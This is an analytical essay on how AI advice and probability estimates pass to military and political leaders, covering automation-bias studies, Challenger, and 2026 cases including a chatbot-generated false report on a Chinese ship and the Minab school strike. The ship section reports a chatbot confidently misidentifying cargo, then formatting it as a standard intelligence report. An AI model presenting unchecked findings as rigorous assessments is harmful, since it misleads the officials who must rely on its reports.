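A veteran commander may know a great deal about hostage rescues but almost nothing about how a classifier fails. The Dunning-Kruger pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make such a commander more trusting, before they learn enough to recognise its limits. The experiments described here did not test this, because they compared different people at one moment rather than following the same officers through a training course.

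### Why the experiments disagree

The studies differ in how easily participants could check the advice, and in what they could do if they were unsure.

| Study | Participants and task | How they could check the advice | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults identifying aircraft | By looking, unless a feature was hidden | 16–25% changed their answers after AI advice, depending on AI background |
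| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public identifying aircraft | By looking, unless a feature was hidden | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel judging strikes | More easily when the system gave explanations | Personnel trusted human intelligence more than the system |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers deciding whether to shoot | By looking at the video | Labels had no significant effect |
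| Shaw and Nave | 1,372 people solving puzzles | By working out the answer | People did better or worse depending on whether the AI was right |

The effort of checking accounts for much of the pattern. The Australian trainees could see the stranger's hands, so they had little need for a label. The puzzle solvers could check the assistant's answer only by doing the work it had saved them. This fits the view that automation bias is a way of saving mental effort, which would also explain why many people take advice on a puzzle but ignore it about something they can see.

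Whether people form their own view before seeing the advice also matters. In the aircraft test, everybody had to give an answer before the advice arrived, and changing it meant admitting a mistake, whereas the puzzle solvers could consult the assistant while they were still thinking. An officer who writes down an estimate before seeing the system's may therefore rely on the system less, which would help if the system is wrong but could hurt if it is right. In the robot experiments, however, participants reversed a decision they had already made.

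The options open to a doubtful person may help explain the Israeli results. An officer who is unsure about a target can refuse to approve the strike, which looks like the safe choice when civilians might die. A puzzle solver has no equivalent, because leaving out an answer gains nothing. The same person might therefore reject a system's target but accept its answer to a puzzle, while holding the same opinion of AI in both cases.

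In some crises, refusing to act is also dangerous. The Patriot crews who shot down allied aircraft in 2003 believed that a missile might be coming towards the people they were defending, so holding fire could also have led to deaths. The prime minister is in a similar position once the captors have begun to kill hostages. A study of strike approvals is a poor guide to such cases, even if many officers took part.

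Feedback can also lead people to over-trust a system's advice or reject it. Dietvorst's participants turned against an algorithm after seeing it fail. In the aircraft test, feedback came only in the practice rounds, before any advice, so participants mainly learned about their own ability. Wartime feedback is often late or misleading. A unit may never learn that it bombed the wrong house, and will then have no reason to lower its opinion of the software that chose the target.

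Experiments on individuals also leave out the organisation. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing orders tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the orders. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. Until such studies are done, the experiment with Israeli personnel does not contradict reports that some units in Gaza approved targets with very little checking, because its participants could follow their own judgement, while a soldier in a targeting unit may have a quota, a superior who wants more targets and a rule that one brief check is enough.

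### Senior leaders and probabilities

Most of these participants were cadets, students of war or ordinary members of the public, and they made decisions that an operator or a junior officer would make. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It was a conjoint survey, in which respondents judge descriptions whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects their judgments.

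The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when people kept some control over it and when there was international oversight. Lushenko argues that this contradicts the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. It shows that officers make distinctions when they have time to consider a written description. But they were saying how far they would trust a system without using one, and the Wharton participants might also have said beforehand that they would check an assistant's answers. Lushenko acknowledges that people may adopt AI because they see others doing so, and that leaders set the example in a military organisation.

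The experiments also gave people labels, answers or recommendations, not a probability that they could weigh against a decision threshold. The closest any of them came was the description of how well tested the aircraft adviser was. People often use advice by moving their own estimate part of the way towards it, and the experiments leave this out. Suppose the prime minister thinks the hostage rescue has a 60% chance of success and a system says 80%. If she gives both estimates equal weight, she arrives at 70%, which is above her 67% threshold, and sends the team. If she gives the system's estimate a quarter of the weight, she arrives at 65% and waits. An experiment that records only whether people accept or reject advice cannot show how much weight they give it.

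A leader may not improve a system's estimate by adding her own judgement. Lushenko cites research in which people and AI did worse together than the better of the two did alone. The prime minister could make a good estimate worse by adjusting it, or be misled by a bad one. She would need to know the system's record to tell which was more likely.

In their 2017 experiments, Friedman and colleagues gave mid-career and senior officers percentages, but those figures came from human analysts. None of the studies described here measured how far a probability from a machine moved senior officials' own estimates under a time limit.

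## What is lost between the system and the senior decision maker

A president or prime minister rarely sees a system's output on a screen. An operator reads it and tells an analyst, the analyst writes a paragraph, a staff officer cuts the paragraph to a line, and an adviser says the line aloud. Each of them can make the estimate easier to use but can also drop something the leader needed to know.

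### Uncertainty absorption

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when people draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on the conclusion without the evidence. The next person can believe or doubt the conclusion but has little means of checking it. March and Simon thought this gave great influence to whoever first turned the evidence into a conclusion, often somebody junior. They expected the process to start closer to the source when the evidence was complicated and the organisation had no good vocabulary for it. Most software output fits this description fairly well, and few people above the operator know how to read it.

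The loss grows when one conclusion depends on another. In the hostage crisis, an analyst is 80% sure that a voice on an intercepted call belongs to one of the captors, and reports that it does. A second analyst takes this as fact, is 80% sure that the call came from the north building, and reports that the captor is there. A third is 80% sure that the hostages are with him, and tells the prime minister that they are in the north building. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, which is below her 67% threshold before anyone considers whether the assault will work. (The chance that the hostages are in the building is slightly higher, since they might be there even if one of the analysts is wrong.)

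One person working alone can make the same mistake. In 1973 the psychologists Charles Gettys, Clinton Kelly and Cameron Peterson found that people reasoning in stages tended to treat their best guess at the first stage as certain.

A prime minister's staff have to leave out some doubts, because she can't listen to every intercept and still decide by morning. But they choose which doubts to leave out before they know how she will use the estimate. If she only wants to know whether to keep negotiating, it may not matter that the drone footage is two days old, but it matters a great deal if she is about to send the team.

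Software can do some of this condensing before anyone is involved. Klare reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said Maven, the American targeting system, had replaced the "eight or nine systems" that commanders used to consult. This saves time, but an officer who had to compare several systems might have noticed when two of them disagreed.

### Advisers who want a particular answer

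Staff who drop a caveat may only be trying to be brief. An adviser who wants the rescue to go ahead has another reason to drop it, and can do so without lying. Suppose the simulated rescue succeeds 75% of the time if the guards are asleep, 55% if they are awake, and 65% overall. An adviser in favour can report the 75% and an opponent the 55%. Both figures are accurate, but the prime minister needs the overall figure. An adviser who knows that she wants at least a two-in-three chance can change her decision by rounding 65% up to 70%.

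A leader could allow for an adviser's enthusiasm by marking down his estimate. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled an adviser who knows more than the leader and wants a somewhat different decision. If she discounts his figures, he has a reason to exaggerate further, so she stops believing exact figures. He can then credibly tell her only that the chance lies in some broad range, and the range widens as their aims diverge. A precise percentage from a committed adviser may therefore carry little more information than "high" or "low". The model assumes that she cannot check what he says. An adviser with a record of scored estimates, or evidence he can show her, is more likely to be believed.

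Officials have softened estimates in practice. Before the Bay of Pigs, the American military chiefs toned down their own committee's assessment. In 1967 the American command in Vietnam resisted an estimate that would have put enemy strength well above the roughly 300,000 it had given the press. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, thought the true total was closer to 600,000. General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, warned in a cable that the higher figure would undercut the image of success the command had been projecting. The CIA eventually accepted a compromise that left part-time militia out of the total. There was a serious argument for excluding them, because many were poorly armed, but Abrams made little use of it in his cable.

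### The Challenger risk figures

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

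Past rocket flights provided evidence for choosing between the estimates. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring the risk to a little under 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. Because the shuttle did, they said, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", apparently reasoning from how safe it needed to be.

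NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%, compared with about one in a million if the risk had been 1 in 100,000.

The managers' number seems to be a separate estimate that nobody had compared with the engineers', rather than the engineers' number with the caveats removed. Feynman suggested that managers may have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep paying, or that they may have believed the figure, which would mean they hardly communicated with their own engineers.

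The night before the launch is a clearer example of information being lost before it reached the decision makers. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the joints. The company advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers at the centre responsible for the boosters challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it although their engineers still objected. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the original advice or the continuing objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. They could have decided against launching without a percentage if they had known that the people who knew the seals best wanted to wait.

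### The Chinese ship report

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

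The Israeli news site Ynetnews summarizes CNN's account in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command took intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Officials looked closely at the report only shortly before the operation was due to start, when military aircraft were already in the air. They found the mistake and called off the operation.

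The chatbot made the error in the first step, but the second step may have done as much to spread it. An officer who sees a chatbot's answer knows roughly what it is, but one who receives a report in the usual format will tend to assume that an analyst has done the usual work. None of the published accounts mentions a probability attached to the finding, so the format created an illusion of rigour without one. An honest probability from the analyst, such as 40%, would have helped, but a figure of 90% from the same chatbot would only have made the error more persuasive.

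Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to convey uncertainty in their briefings long before AI. In her view, AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That description is plausible, but whether it is right depends on what the analyst could have checked. According to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*, it is unclear whether the analyst knew that the chatbot got the cargo wrong, or what checks the report passed before it reached the people preparing the operation.

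The story rests entirely on anonymous sources, and some parts have fewer sources than others. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four people told CNN the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were airborne. Only one person said the report "almost started a war." The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN and that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment.

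CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Without knowing the cargo, outsiders can't judge how bad the mistake was. Some industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses, and a human analyst might have misread those too.

### The Minab school strike

Nobody checked the claim about the ship until the last moment. In the case of the school in Minab, Iran, somebody had noticed the problem years before the American missile strike of 28 February 2026, but the correction did not reach the people choosing targets.

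By 2016, satellite images showed a separate entrance to the school and a fence between it and the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that images from 2018 showed a football pitch, brightly painted walls and children's play markings.

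In June, Bloomberg reported what happened to the correction, in an article the Los Angeles Times carried as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). People familiar with the Pentagon's investigation said that an analyst had remarked on the changes in 2019, in a digital tool with no link to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. The remark had no route to the commanders, which is a different problem from uncertainty absorption, where someone summarises a remark and its meaning is lost.

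The database dates from the 1980s and often relies on people entering changes by hand. Government auditors wrote in 2020 that it was "unable to meet current needs", and its replacement is years late. Outdated target data was a problem well before the current AI systems. In the mid-2010s, some American data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update the critical targets there.

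CNN's July report, summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), suggests that one warning did reach senior officers. The Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts when a record needed fresh checks, and commanders in a hurry set them aside. "It was obviously old info," one source said. According to Straight Arrow News, two of CNN's sources said this haste directly contributed to the school strike, while officials neither confirmed nor denied the account.

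Commanders could learn from such an alert that a record was old, but not that the building had become a school. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was over ten years old, so commanders may have seen the same alert many times, usually on sites that were still military. The warning is easy to dismiss when considering one target at a time, but if old records are right 95% of the time, about 20 out of 400 will be wrong. Staff had updated mobile and more threatening sites first. That makes sense for missile launchers, which move, but a building's use can also change.

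The commanders' own government was also partly responsible for their shortage of time. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said this pace had left less time for checks. But Washington had chosen when to begin, whereas a Patriot crew has to respond when a missile appears to be on its way. American doctrine makes a further review of the intelligence on a target optional. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this review for the opening day would be "unthinkable", and Central Command did vet targets before the war. However, its team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, although officials later restored a handful of posts.

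Accounts of the software's role in the error have changed. Klare writes that in March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Zee News explains the over-reliance by saying that some Central Command staff expected Maven to identify old or conflicting intelligence, which it did not do before the strike.

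There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or selected the school by itself. Palantir, its developer, says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, some staff relied on the software for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility, which would be an error of omission. Palantir later built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target, so software could apparently help with that check.

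The public still has no official findings on this. The investigation had been nearly complete for months by October, when The Straits Times reported that Pentagon officials meant to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was directly responsible for the attack, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. That finding does not address what part software played. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was to blame. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to nearly 200.

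### When a chain of people catches the error

The ship incident also supports a more hopeful view of long chains of command, because people further along the chain caught a chatbot's dangerous mistake before anyone boarded the ship. If three reviewers each independently catch half of all errors, only one error in eight gets past all three.

It is difficult to make reviewers independent of one another. Reviewers who read the same conclusion without the evidence will tend to miss the same errors, as will warning systems that depend on the same satellite. Extra reviewers may even do harm. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, has argued that people can become less careful when they know that others are also on guard.

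Nobody has reported who questioned the ship report, or why, but the circumstances made it easier to question than the Minab target record. Officials had one ship to consider instead of 1,000 targets, and getting aircraft and a boarding party into position took time. The obvious danger of a clash with China gave everyone a reason to look again. When officials did, they could trace the report to the analyst and the chatbot. An officer who reread the Minab target record would have found the same outdated description, because the correction was in another system.

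News of an error must also reach the people who can act on it. Thiokol's engineers saw the danger to Challenger in time, but their objections got no further than middle managers. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, describe a better response on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson. A seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended the seaman at a ceremony, which showed other sailors that reporting a mistake would not ruin them.

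No one knows how often staff catch false reports from AI. One of CNN's sources said the ship was not an isolated case, but there is no published count of such errors, and people may never discover the ones they act on. Catching one error just before an operation could mean that the checks are reliable or that someone happened to ask the right question.

A leader can also bypass the chain of reporting and ask the analysts directly. Feynman once asked three NASA engineers and their manager to write down, separately, the chance that a shuttle's main engine would fail in flight. The engineers' answers were between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, then said 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him. The exercise needs only slips of paper, so a prime minister could do the same with her analysts in the middle of a crisis. But Feynman knew who had worked on the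 engine, while an official reading the report on the Chinese ship would first have had to discover that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

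## How to report a probability honestly in a crisis briefing

A prime minister who is given an estimate of 70% also needs to know which event it refers to, how good the evidence is, who or what produced the number and what could change it. Psychologists have tested some ways of adding this information to a briefing, mostly on members of the public. The case for other methods rests on arithmetic or common sense.

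### Official scales of probability words

The American and British governments and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change each tie a short list of words to ranges of percentages. American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick. According to the UK government, Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, devised it in the early 2000s. The government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current version. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) lists the climate panel's terms.

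| American directive | British yardstick | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: below 1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: below 10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: below 33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | More likely than not: above 50% |
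| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: about 55–75% | Likely: above 66% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: above 90% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% or more | Virtually certain: above 99% |

The American and British lists of probability terms look alike, but the same estimate can fall under quite different terms. An American analyst calls a 40% risk "unlikely", while a British analyst calls it a "realistic possibility". A minister who reads both before a joint operation might think the two allies disagree.

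The climate panel's ranges overlap. "Likely" covers everything above 66%, including 95%, although a reader might reasonably assume that it stops where "very likely" begins. The British ranges have gaps. An analyst who puts the chance at 77% has to move to 75% or 80% to find a word, but this is a minor problem, since few analysts can tell 77% from 75%. No word fits an estimate of exactly 50%, which is a stranger omission because advisers in a crisis often think the odds are even.

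For the hostage rescue, the range for "likely" on both government scales includes the prime minister's 67% threshold, so a briefing that uses only that word doesn't show whether the estimate is above or below the threshold. The word "probably" in the 1964 survey has the same weakness.

The UK government prefers words to numbers because a figure such as 55% might look too precise. It also wants to stop analysts from writing that something "might happen", which implies a judgement the analyst hasn't stated.

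A scale works better if it matches the way readers already use the words. Ho and colleagues built one from Canadian analysts' ratings and tested it against British analysts' interpretations of the same terms. On average, 79% of those interpretations fell within the new scale's ranges, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for an older British one. The current British yardstick is a later version of that older scale, and the UK government reports that academic research informed it.

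### Words with numbers beside them

David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether putting numbers next to probability words helps readers. They showed people eight sentences from the climate panel's reports. One group saw words such as "very likely" with a link to the official definitions, and the other saw the numerical definition in brackets after the word. According to Wintle and colleagues, readers' estimates matched the panel's meaning 27% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second. The first group followed the link only about one time in eight, so they were mostly reading the words alone.

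Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with the American scale and added a group that saw no definitions. Their 924 volunteers, more than half Australian, read eight sentences from US intelligence reports and gave the lowest, highest and most likely percentage they thought the writer of each sentence meant. The researchers mainly measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges overlap by 10 of the 19 percentage points they span together, or 53%.

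Average agreement was 66% when the range appeared in brackets and 32% when readers saw only the words. Neither a link to the full table nor a definition that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over the word helped substantially. Agreement was well short of complete even with the bracketed range, which participants could simply copy.

The analyst should put the number in the sentence, because a briefing paper with definitions in an appendix is much like a web page that links to them: both make readers look elsewhere. Including the number also guards against a bias in how people read probability words. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises research in which readers of these words underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. In the 1964 survey that the CIA published alongside Kent's essay, policy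 officials also generally read the same words as lower probabilities than analysts did.

"Likely (55–80%)" is clear but too wide for the rescue. Ho and colleagues recommend combining a phrase with a number, and giving a narrower range than the official one when the evidence allows it. An analyst could write "likely, about 70%". The word "about" helps because, as they point out, some people read a bare figure as "at least" that much and others as "at most".

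### Whether ranges cost trust

An analyst may worry that giving a range of 60 to 80% will look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a warning that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". All of them rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report.

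| | Figure alone | Figure and range | Figure and vague warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

When the researchers pooled the four experiments, the vague warning lowered trust in the number by 0.55 of a standard deviation, while the range lowered it by only about 0.15. The range made almost no difference to trust in the source. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment, and those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" trusted the figure as much as those who saw 3.9% alone.

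"About 70%, with a range of 60 to 80%" seems safer than "60 to 80%" alone, because readers in the third experiment trusted a range less if it had no central figure. They also disliked "plus or minus", though the fourth experiment did not confirm this.

The researchers also tried halving and doubling the width of the range, but this hardly changed readers' sense of how uncertain the figure was. Readers noticed that there was a range but apparently not how wide it was. A prime minister might therefore react to "40 to 90%" much as she would to "65 to 75%", unless she compares both ends with her threshold.

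These experiments concerned facts about the present, but a briefing is usually about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues extended the work to COVID-19 in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). They surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about how many infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and 2,309 people in the UK about current or projected deaths. Ranges again had little effect on trust, including for projections, while vague warnings could reduce trust in both the numbers and their source. However, Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw projected COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number did.

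The participants were members of the public with no decision to make, and a leader under pressure may be less patient with a range. She may also be right to trust an uncertain number less. Van der Bles and colleagues say the same of their participants, some of whom may never have considered that unemployment figures are estimates. An analyst should care more about whether the leader still trusts the people who will brief her tomorrow, and in the study, ranges reduced trust in the source of the number very little.

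### Likelihood and analytic confidence

The official scales describe how likely an event is. Agencies usually report the quality of the evidence separately, as high, moderate or low confidence. The UK government bases this rating on the sources, how rigorously analysts examined them, and how complex or fast-changing the subject is.

ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because listeners can confuse the two. Suppose an analyst says, "We have high confidence that the hostages are likely to be in the north building." The analyst means that good evidence supports a 55–80% chance that they are there, but a hurried listener may hear "high confidence" and conclude that they are almost certainly there.

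This rule came from complaints by senior readers. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, described the history in a 2019 paper. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), ordered that the President's Daily Brief put probability and confidence in separate statements, and ODNI adopted the rule in 2015. Agencies still disagreed about what confidence meant, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate", which told readers little. Climate scientists have had similar trouble. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of the climate panel's special reports, notes criticism that the distinctions between the panel's scales remain unclear.

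Weak evidence should also affect the probability, which is part of the difficulty. NIU gives a hypothetical example in which analysts write that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow and that they have low confidence in this judgement, and it calls the combination nonsensical. That seems right for a dramatic claim, since nobody should be nearly certain of an invasion on poor evidence. But an analyst who knows almost nothing about Sylvania could be nearly certain that it will *not* invade tomorrow, because an invasion is very unlikely on any given day.

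Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, proposes a rule for such cases. The analyst starts from the base rate and moves towards a judgement of the particular case only as far as the evidence justifies. Suppose half of similar rescues have succeeded and the planners think this one has a 90% chance. If moderate confidence earns their view half the weight, the reported figure is 70%. If low confidence earns it a quarter, the figure is 60%. (The weights are invented.)

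If the analyst lowers the estimate to allow for thin evidence, the leader gets a single usable number, but she can't tell from it how thin the evidence is. If the analyst adds that confidence is low and the leader lowers the number again, she counts the same weakness twice. The simplest remedy is to tell her that the estimate already allows for it.

I think the briefer should also give the reason for the rating, whether or not the briefing keeps the label. "We have one informant, and the drone footage is two days old" is more useful to a prime minister than "low confidence", because she can ask about the informant. The British system moves in this direction by attaching a written statement to each rating that explains what causes the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how analysts could reduce it.

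### Assumptions, sources and the chance of failure

ODNI tells analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on, explain what follows if that assumption is wrong, and name the signs that would change their judgement. PHIA, the office of Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, asks analysts to separate judgements that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions.

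One assumption can reverse the decision about the rescue. If the 70% estimate is based on the hostages still being in the building, even a 10% chance that the captors have moved them lowers it to 63%, so the briefer must say whether the estimate already includes that risk.

The briefer should also name the source of the figure. ODNI's directive requires analysts to describe their sources and methods. It has no separate rule for software, but the same principle should apply. If a simulation produced the 70%, the leader needs to hear the simulation's most doubtful assumption. If the number is a classifier's score, she needs to know how often objects with that score have proved genuine in the same area. If a language model supplied it, the briefer should say so and name who checked it. The officers who planned to board the Chinese ship might have asked questions sooner if they had read in the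 first line of the report that the source was a chatbot.

When a person has adjusted a machine's figure, as often happens, it is better to give both numbers and the reason for the change. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief suggests giving an AI model the same reports as the analysts, asking it for a probability and comparing its answer with theirs. This could usefully challenge the analysts' estimate if they write it down first.

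Finally, the briefer should state the chance of failure beside the chance of success, because people can choose differently depending on which they hear. Stating both, as in "70% to succeed, 30% to fail", is a precaution that adds only a few words. The framing experiments described earlier showed the problem but did not test whether stating both chances prevents it.

### What probability would I need before acting?

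The leader should ask herself this before she hears the estimate, so that the figure does not influence her answer. With the values used so far, the answer is 67%. If she values failure at −150 instead of −200, she needs only 60%, and at −300 she needs 75%. If she cannot choose between these values, an estimate of 70% does not settle the decision, however accurate it is.

She may also want to keep the answer to herself until the advisers have given their figures, so that nobody rounds an estimate up to meet it.

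### What would waiting buy?

At 70%, sending the team now has an expected value of +10. Suppose the prime minister could instead wait and learn for certain whether the rescue would work. There is a 70% chance that she would learn it would succeed, in which case she would send the team and gain 100. There is a 30% chance that she would learn it would fail, in which case she would hold the team back, which is worth 0. The expected value is:

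0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

Perfect information raises the expected value from 10 to 70, so waiting for more information can add at most 60, minus any loss from the delay. If the delay would lower the expected value by more than 60, she should not wait, whatever her staff hope to find out.

Real information is never perfect. Suppose a hidden camera would show whether the guards are careless enough for the rescue to work, and would be right 90% of the time. In 100 such crises, the rescue would succeed in 70 and fail in 30. The camera would correctly favour a rescue in 63 of the 70 and wrongly favour one in 3 of the 30. If the prime minister sent the team only in those 66 cases, the average result over all 100 would be:

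(63 × 100 − 3 × 200) / 100 = 57

The camera is therefore worth 47 more than acting now. The same calculation for a second informant who is right only 60% of the time gives 18, a gain of 8.

Waiting also carries a risk. If there is a 30% chance that the captors kill a hostage during the wait, and the prime minister counts that death as a loss of 50, the expected loss from waiting is 15.

| What she waits for | Expected value before the cost of delay | Gain over acting now | Gain after subtracting 15 for delay |
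|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| Camera, right 90% of the time | 57 | 47 | 32 |
| Informant, right 60% of the time | 18 | 8 | −7 |

She should wait for the camera but not for the informant.

Information has no value for this decision if it cannot change the choice. There is no point in waiting for a report that might move the estimate to 68% or 74%, because both are above the threshold. Information is worth most when the estimate is close to the threshold. If the chance of success were 95%, by contrast, acting now would be worth 85 and even perfect information would add only 10.

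These calculations are weak because they rely on guesses about how reliable the camera is and how much harm the delay would do. The rescue may also become harder by morning if the captors bring in more guards. But a prime minister who waits has already guessed at both the camera's reliability and the harm from delay, and asking the question at least makes those guesses explicit.

### A poor briefing and an honest one

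Here is a poor version of the rescue estimate:

> Prime Minister, we have high confidence that the rescue is likely to succeed. The system puts it at 70%.

The first sentence mixes confidence with likelihood. "The system" could mean a simulation, a classifier or a chatbot, and the prime minister does not hear what assumptions the figure depends on or whether it would help to wait.

An honest version might be:

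> If the team goes in tonight, we think there is about a 70% chance that it frees the hostages and about a 30% chance that it fails and people die. Our analysts all saw the same evidence, and their estimates range from 60 to 80%. The evidence is thin, with only one informant and drone footage from two days ago. We have already allowed for that, and for the risk that the hostages have been moved. The 70% is our own figure. A simulation gave 78%, but it assumed that the guards would be asleep. By four o'clock we can have a camera in place that should be right nine times in ten. Depending on what it shows, we would then put the chance of success at about 95% or about 20%. We think there is a 30% chance that the captors kill someone while we wait.

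This takes about a minute to read aloud. The 67% threshold falls within the range of 60 to 80%, so the prime minister learns that some of her analysts' figures are high enough to support a rescue tonight and others are not. If she had to decide at once and found the analysts equally credible, the central figure of 70% would still narrowly support the rescue.

The range of 60 to 80% describes disagreement about the present evidence. The briefer gives the camera's likely effect separately because the range does not show how far the estimate could move by four o'clock. A leader who thought the range covered both would badly underestimate what the camera could add. With the values used above, waiting for the camera is worth 42 (57 − 15) and going in now is worth 10, but after the poor briefing the leader would probably have sent the team.

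### Keeping score

The prime minister could better judge "about 70%" if somebody had recorded the same analysts' earlier estimates and what then happened. ODNI makes American agencies review their reports against its standards, but checking whether a report explains its uncertainty properly doesn't measure how often events the agency rates 70% likely actually happen.

A useful record has to define the event and the deadline before the outcome is known. If four of six hostages survive, people can disagree about whether "the rescue succeeds" came true, so a better entry is "all six hostages are alive and in our hands by 6 a.m." The record should also show whether a person or a program produced each figure. Otherwise an analyst who passes on a good simulation's results will get credit for its accuracy, and nobody will notice if the analyst's adjustments make the results less accurate.

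If the prime minister calls off the rescue, nobody will find out whether it would have worked. Staff can still check the smaller estimates behind the decision against what happened, such as whether the hostages were in the north building, whether the camera was ready by four and whether the captors killed anyone before dawn. Checking these estimates also gives staff many more results to learn from. A well-calibrated analyst who gives 20 estimates of 70% will usually see between 10 and 18 come true, so a low count may be bad luck. With 200 such estimates, the usual range is about 127 to 153, and a result of 110 would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

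### When there are only five minutes

Many practitioners will object that nobody has time for this in a real crisis, but "about 70%" is as quick to say on the phone as a verbal label. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief, who found the seven-point scale too cumbersome for phone calls and quick emails, proposes a scale with only four bands. That would be quicker to use but even less help with a threshold of 67%.

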